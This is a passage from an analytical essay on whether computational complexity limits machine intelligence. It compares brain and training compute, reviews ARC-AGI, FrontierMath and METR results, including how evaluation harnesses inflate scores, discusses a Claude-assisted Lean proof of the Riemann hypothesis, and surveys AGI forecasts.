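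The same distinction applies to a similar worry about neuroscience. Ozkirli (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, argues that complexity may stop researchers from working out which brain measurements go with which behaviour. That would make it harder to build a machine by copying the brain, but training one doesn't require that knowledge.

*Modern Alchemy*, by Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, continues the case against makeism with the history of porcelain. They describe copying a substance as a search through possible ingredients and methods for a product with the right properties. Thirty possible ingredients allow about a billion combinations, before anyone chooses how to mix or fire them. Europeans did not make true porcelain until 1708, roughly four centuries after Chinese potters developed it.

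Guest and colleagues use the example to argue that studying the mind as a substance conflicts with believing that it computes. The example also shows that a search through a huge number of possibilities can succeed, as the Europeans' did. They later found a different recipe that served the same purpose, bone china, which contained the ash of cattle bones and was whiter and thinner than other porcelain. An AI developer who cares only about task performance is similarly free to find a different solution. Van Rooij and colleagues' definition of success leaves this out because it counts only behaviour that people might show.

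### Evolution and childhood

Human minds exist, so some physical process must have produced them. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) argues that anyone who thinks that the universe is purely physical, but that no physical process can tractably produce human-level language, must accept one of two conclusions. Either fast methods for NP problems exist, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He finds the first easier to believe, although it is an unpopular view.

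A third possibility is that evolution's task was easier than Ingenia's. Evolution didn't have to match a standard fixed in advance. It produced animals that could talk and plan, and we now call what they do human behaviour. One could therefore accept that evolution found a mind by a feasible search and still doubt that an engineer can reproduce that particular mind. This reply doesn't help much against a developer who wants only equal task performance, since there may be many ways to write a good review or fix a piece of software.

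Evolution may also have produced human intelligence by luck. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one planet in a trillion, anyone asking how likely it was would live on such a planet. Our existence therefore shows that evolution can produce minds, but it is weak evidence about how often it does.

Childhood is better evidence, because it has happened billions of times and children do have to match an existing standard. A child who learns Japanese in Tokyo might have learned Yoruba if raised in Lagos. Children learn to speak like the people around them in a few years, from a limited number of examples, with a brain that runs on about 20 watts. Van Rooij and colleagues apply their theorem to language, among other abilities, so children are a counterexample to any claim that no feasible method can learn language.

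A child's brain comes prepared to learn, but that preparation is itself an inductive bias, and Ingenia is allowed to use any bias. The inherited part also has to fit in a genome of at most 775 megabytes, so a starting point that makes human learning feasible exists and has a short description. We can't tell from childhood learning how hard such a starting point is to find.

### Computing power for a lifetime and for evolution

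Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds. At Carlsmith's tentative figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs the equivalent of about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. If the true rate were a hundred times higher, at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the total would be about 10²⁶ FLOP.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used a lifetime figure of this kind in a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. She also estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, from the first neurons to modern humans, performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Spread over a billion years, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. Most of it comes from very small animals such as worms, because there have been so many of them.

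The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the training compute of well-known models. Developers rarely publish these figures themselves, so the values are approximate.

| Process | Total operations (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ |
| A brain for 30 years, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ |
| Training GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| A brain for 30 years, at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10²⁶ |
| Training Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ |
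| Evolution of nervous systems (Cotra's estimate) | 10⁴¹ |

When Cotra wrote her report, the largest language model had used about a third as much training compute as the lower lifetime figure. GPT-4 used about 20 times that figure. Grok 4 used about 500 times the lower figure and five times the higher one.

The comparison depends on how much biological detail matters. Imitating every neuron to the millisecond for 30 years would take about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP if each neuron required 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, the amount used by the smallest network that imitates a rat's pyramidal cell. That is more than twice Grok 4's total, but the estimate is probably too high because most neurons in the brain are simpler.

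Training with more computation than a human brain uses in a lifetime doesn't guarantee a mind, because evolution had already settled the newborn brain's layout, the rules by which its synapses change, and what a baby finds interesting or painful. AI developers choose a design and start with mostly random parameters. Training therefore has to supply some of what evolution provided as well as what a child learns, so the right comparison lies somewhere between 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ FLOP.

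That range is too wide to be much use for prediction. Grok 4's total is about 200 trillion times smaller than the evolution figure, so if training had to repeat evolution, it would be infeasible for a long time. But there are good reasons to think training can be far more efficient. Natural selection uses little information about each animal beyond how many offspring it leaves, whereas the usual training method calculates how every parameter should change to reduce an error. Engineers can also keep a good design and improve it deliberately, and their systems don't have to find food or fight off parasites.

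Cotra treated the evolution figure as a rough upper bound, but training could take more computation than that. The figure counts only the computation inside nervous systems, and a developer rerunning evolution would also have to simulate the animals' environment. It also doesn't account for luck, since a second run might not produce anything like a human.

### How much data people and models need

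People also learn from far fewer words than large language models do. Mordecki estimates that a person encounters 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood, while the largest models train on around 10¹³ words or tokens. At 160 words per minute, an ordinary pace for a talk, someone listening day and night would need almost 120,000 years to hear 10¹³ words.

The lower end of Mordecki's range for people is more realistic. Over 18 years, 10⁸ words is about 15,000 a day, or an hour and a half of speech. Reaching 10⁹ would take about 16 hours of speech every day, though a keen reader could reach it a little faster. So the largest models are probably trained on tens of thousands of times as many words as a person hears or reads.

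Words are only part of what a child learns from. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, points to young children as evidence that there is far more to intelligence than language. At the limit of 10⁸ bits per second given earlier, the optic nerves of a child who is awake 16 hours a day could carry up to about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits in 18 years. At about five bits per word, the model's 10¹³ words contain 5 × 10¹³ bits, roughly 800 times less.

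Vision can't be the whole explanation, though, since most of what the eye sends is repetitive and children born blind still learn to talk and reason. These children can touch things, move about and ask questions, so they can choose what to find out next. A model that learns from a fixed collection of text can't choose this way, although developers now also train models by letting them attempt problems and rewarding correct answers.

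The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that human-level systems need a "world model", an internal model that predicts what will happen next. Guerzhoy classes this as an argument about learning. Large networks can represent such a model, so the doubt is whether they can learn it from text alone. He finds that many criticisms of language models are also doubts about learning, even when the critics seem to be saying that the models are incapable of something in principle.

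People may also get more out of each word because they process it more thoroughly. Dividing 10²⁴ FLOP by 10⁸ to 10⁹ words gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP for each word a person encounters. If GPT-4 trained on 10¹³ tokens, it used about 2 × 10¹² FLOP for each one, at least 500 times less. This comparison overstates how much computation the brain devotes to each word, since most of its effort goes to seeing, moving and keeping the body going. Still, it suggests that today's models use a lot of data partly because that has been the cheaper way to train them, and that developers might be able to replace some of the data with more computation.

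How much this inefficiency matters depends on the task. Programming and school mathematics have millions of worked examples, so a model that needs many examples can still do well. A doctor facing a new disease, or an employee in an undocumented job, may have only a handful of cases to learn from. A model can learn these tasks only if its earlier training has prepared it to learn quickly, as evolution prepared the child. Developers would have to do that preparation only once, because they can copy the trained parameters to any number of machines, whereas every child has to start again from birth.

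## What AI performance shows about the remaining distance

Trained AI systems can take the same tests as people, even if their training was inefficient, and their scores are evidence about how much computing an ability requires. If a machine performs a task as well as people do, its memory and computing power are enough for that task, however much of the brain people use for it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½ in 1997, so chess at that level requires no more computing than Deep Blue had.

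Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network of 75 million parameters that solved about 76 per cent of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of general reasoning. Training the network and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. A brain has over a million times as many synapses as this network has parameters, so these puzzles seem to require far fewer connections than a brain has.

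However, the company trained the network on ARC puzzles, and the network solved only about 17 per cent of the harder puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Its ARC-AGI-1 result puts an upper limit on the computing needed for those puzzles, but not for reasoning in general. Unlike a person who can solve them, the network cannot plan a holiday or explain the solution to a friend.

Matching human scores also doesn't show that a machine works like a brain. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on these puzzles, reports that how hard a task is for people doesn't correlate with how hard it is for AI systems. This suggests that people and machines solve the tasks differently. If so, a machine that succeeds at one task might still fail at another that people find just as easy.

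### Puzzles that people find easy

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a pattern or to drop every object to the bottom. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and general knowledge doesn't help.

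*H-ARC* (2024) had about ten people recruited online attempt each puzzle, and 98.8 per cent of the puzzles were solved by at least one of them. The study concluded that human intelligence could in principle solve any of the puzzles, "unlike any AI model reported so far". By September 2026, several models were scoring 98.5 per cent.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids of ARC-AGI-1 but used rules with more steps. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for the earlier test. In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats scores below 5 per cent as noise. According to *Results*, a list kept by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, GPT-5.6 reached 92.5 per cent in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8 per cent in November.

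The designers want puzzles that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A low score on a new version therefore partly reflects how they chose the puzzles, and it exaggerates how far machines are behind people in general. For the same reason, a machine that later solves nearly all of them has overcome a weakness the designers looked for.

High scores on the first two versions may partly reflect practice. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 received grids as numbers, with no mention of colours or ARC. The model's reasoning still used the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model was trained on a lot of ARC data. A developer could also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, so that few of the test's rules would be new to it.

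ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover them by trial and error. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones.

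The scoring rewards players who learn quickly. If a typical successful person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the machine needs *a*, the machine's score for that level is roughly

(*h*/*a*)².

A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total, so a machine that never got past the first level of any game would score at most 6.7 per cent. The best model at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent, so it must have failed to finish even the first level efficiently in most of the games.

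The claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished all its levels. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. A machine can therefore outscore a typical person on this test and still fall well short of a perfect score.

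Progress was slow at first and then very fast. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 and 0.18 per cent for those two models, slightly below the best score at release. Later models did much better, even without special settings from their developers:

| Model | Date of result | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
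| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

An AI system's score on one test can be a poor predictor of its score on another. In the same month, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, although people can solve both.

### How one model scored both 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both the 62.7 per cent score and a better-known score of 99.9 per cent for the same model on the same games. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back.

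The standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after each move and carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its models to preserve that reasoning between moves and condense the earlier part of a long game so that the model can keep using it.

These features mattered more than how long the model reasoned. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score with the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. Sol's score on the public games also rose with similar features, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

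The 62.7 per cent figure is the right one for measuring progress between models. The 99.9 per cent figure seems fairer for judging whether a machine can match people, because people remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer, but not a harness built for the test.

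An earlier experiment shows why he makes this distinction. Researchers built harnesses around a few of the public games. With one harness, Opus 4.6's score on the game TR87 rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but its score on BP35 stayed at 0. The harness's designers had supplied part of the strategy, and it didn't work in every game.

The TR87 result also shows why failure is weaker evidence than success. Success shows that a machine's resources are enough for a task. But Opus 4.6 scored 0 because it lacked a suitable method, even though it had enough computing power to play TR87 well, as the harness later showed.

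With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after machines learned to finish the games. Large models need far more words in training than a child does, but this result shows a trained model can learn some new things from less experience than a person needs.

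This kind of learning is limited because taking notes during a game does not change a model's parameters. Someone who learns a game on Monday can usually still play it on Friday, but a model would need its notes again or further training.

Astra was also expensive to run. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, whereas the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted. The foundation estimates that the energy a brain uses during one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. The price of an AI service covers hardware and profit as well as energy, so we can't compare efficiency directly from these figures. But they do suggest that the games require much less computing than Astra used.

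Some of the improvement may again come from practice, since developers have known the format of the games since March 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a separate private collection of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. One would expect this pattern if Anthropic had trained Opus 5 on similar games, though Witness can't show what the training data contained. OpenAI also released Astra after the format became public, so the same doubt applies to its score.

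By November 2026, ARC Prize listed scores of 97.7 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100 per cent for GPT-6.2. The list doesn't name the harnesses, but its entry for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so the other scores may also depend on harness features like the adapter's. ARC Prize doesn't regard such scores as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed goals and their rules involve no chance, unlike most situations people face.

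### Research mathematics

Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult maths problems. A computer can check the answers, but finding one may take a specialist weeks. The outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the best score in July 2025 was about 5 per cent on the original 50 problems. OpenAI claims 98 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected many of the problems in June 2026 and kept 43 in Tier 4. However, the corrections can't explain such a large increase.

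FrontierMath problems have known answers, so a sceptic can wonder whether a model has seen something close to the solution. Open problems avoid this doubt. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero and implies that the prime numbers are spread out very regularly.

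Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof ran to 17 million lines. Two organisations that support Lean and its library of mathematics certified it a day later, after running several independent checking programs. They also confirmed that the statement it proves is the Riemann hypothesis, since a correct proof of a different statement would not settle the hypothesis.

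This is strong evidence that a machine can contribute new ideas, but people and machines shared the work. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project to a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances involving some mathematics beyond his command. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. We don't know whether Claude would have succeeded without Alpöge's guidance, and Alpöge could hardly have written 17 million lines without Claude.

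A single famous success also doesn't show how often such attempts fail. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Tony Feng, Trieu Trinh and colleagues, 2026) is useful mainly because it counts the failures. The team ran Google's Gemini on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open, and resolved 13. Five of the solutions seemed to be new, while the other eight already existed in papers that the database had missed. The study came out early in 2026, so newer models would probably do better.

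### Longer tasks and reliability

Most puzzles and test questions take people minutes or hours, but much of their work takes weeks. The research organisation METR measures how AI models' success rates change as tasks get longer. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to estimate the model's chance of success at each task length. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

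METR estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time. Its estimates rise from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. An estimate requires enough tasks that the model fails, and METR has few tasks longer than 16 hours, so one or two lucky results could change the estimate substantially.

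The horizon also falls sharply if the model has to be more reliable. In METR's original 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at a 50 per cent success rate but only about 15 minutes at 80 per cent. Even 80 per cent isn't high enough for many jobs. A project with ten steps that each succeed 80 per cent of the time will succeed only about 11 per cent of the time if nobody can correct a mistake.

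Newer models still give inconsistent answers. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test in which models use real spreadsheets and reports to answer questions, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

The model's accuracy on a single attempt must therefore be between 62.5 and 91 per cent. It would be 62.5 per cent if the model always got some questions right and always got the rest wrong, and about 91 per cent if every question were equally hard, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.625. A business would need to check the work in either case. But human analysts make mistakes too, and without their score on the same questions we can't say how large the gap is between them and the model.

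Open-ended research is harder still, because it includes deciding what is worth doing. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both resulting studies. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave a similar result.

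Two cases can't establish a general rule, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way. The models are also older than the one that worked on the Riemann hypothesis. Still, the study covers whether an experiment was worth running, which no computer can check. The mathematics results leave out this kind of judgment, because mathematicians agreed long ago that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving, and a computer can check whether a proof is correct.

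None of these tests covers physical work. ARC-AGI-3 excludes it by design, and its games are turn-based, so they don't depend on quick reactions. A machine could get a perfect score on everything described here and still be unable to change a tyre, because it lacked either a suitable body or the skill to control one.

### What each position predicts

Someone who thinks the brain's computational complexity has an upper bound that machines can reach should expect machines to eventually pass every fixed test of mental ability. The record so far is consistent with that prediction. But the prediction has no deadline, so a test that machines still fail doesn't count against it.

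Someone who thinks human thought has no fixed limit should expect people to keep showing abilities that machines lack. A fourth ARC test on which machines score 1 per cent would not be good evidence for this view, because the designers look for tasks that current machines fail. Scores on a new test will therefore start low whether or not human thought has a fixed limit.

A more informative measure would be whether such tasks are getting harder to find. ARC-AGI-1 remained hard for AI systems for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for less than a year and a half and ARC-AGI-3 for about six months. The designers have also moved from puzzles that take people half a minute to ones that take several minutes. This suggests that they are running out of short puzzles that people can solve and machines can't. These trends may also reflect how much more money and effort companies now put into well-known tests.

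Deutsch's version of the no-limit view is hard to test in this way. He thinks current programs can't choose their own aims. In ARC-AGI-3 the model has to discover the goal, but the designers chose it in advance, and Riemann posed his problem long before Claude existed. The mathematician Mordecki wrote in November 2026 that AI systems don't yet seem able to produce new theories or essentially new problems, but that it is "probably a matter of time". If they start to, a defender of the no-limit view could name another ability as the one that matters. Mordecki recalls that chess lost its aura as a great intellectual activity once a computer could beat the best player. To make the view testable, its supporters would have to say in advance which achievement would change their minds.

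The proof of the Riemann hypothesis weakens the intuition that progress on the deepest problems in mathematics requires non-computational insight, but it doesn't refute Penrose's claim that mathematical understanding goes beyond computation. Penrose's argument concerns truths that a machine's own formal system can't prove. Lean is a formal system, and a machine that listed every possible Lean proof in order of length would eventually find this one.

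The results bear more directly on the view that a bounded mind is too hard to find by training. If today's systems are the "decoys" that van Rooij and colleagues describe, they should fail rigorous tests. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are a fairly rigorous test, and machines now pass it. The uneven results on Witness and the rejected research studies are closer to what van Rooij and colleagues would expect. Together, these results are evidence against the claim that training can't produce abilities of this kind, but they don't show whether it can produce all of them.

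### What forecasters expect

Experts disagree widely about how long the remaining progress will take. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, while superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 2047.

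Forecasts on the website Metaculus were much earlier. In July 2026, the median forecast from about 1,900 forecasters for the "first general AI system" was October 2032.

Part of the difference comes from the definitions. The institute's AGI has to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a much higher standard than matching a typical person. The Metaculus question sets a lower standard for mental work, but it also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car.

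Both forecasts came before GPT-6 Astra and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Even before then, the institute had said recent test results suggested that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.
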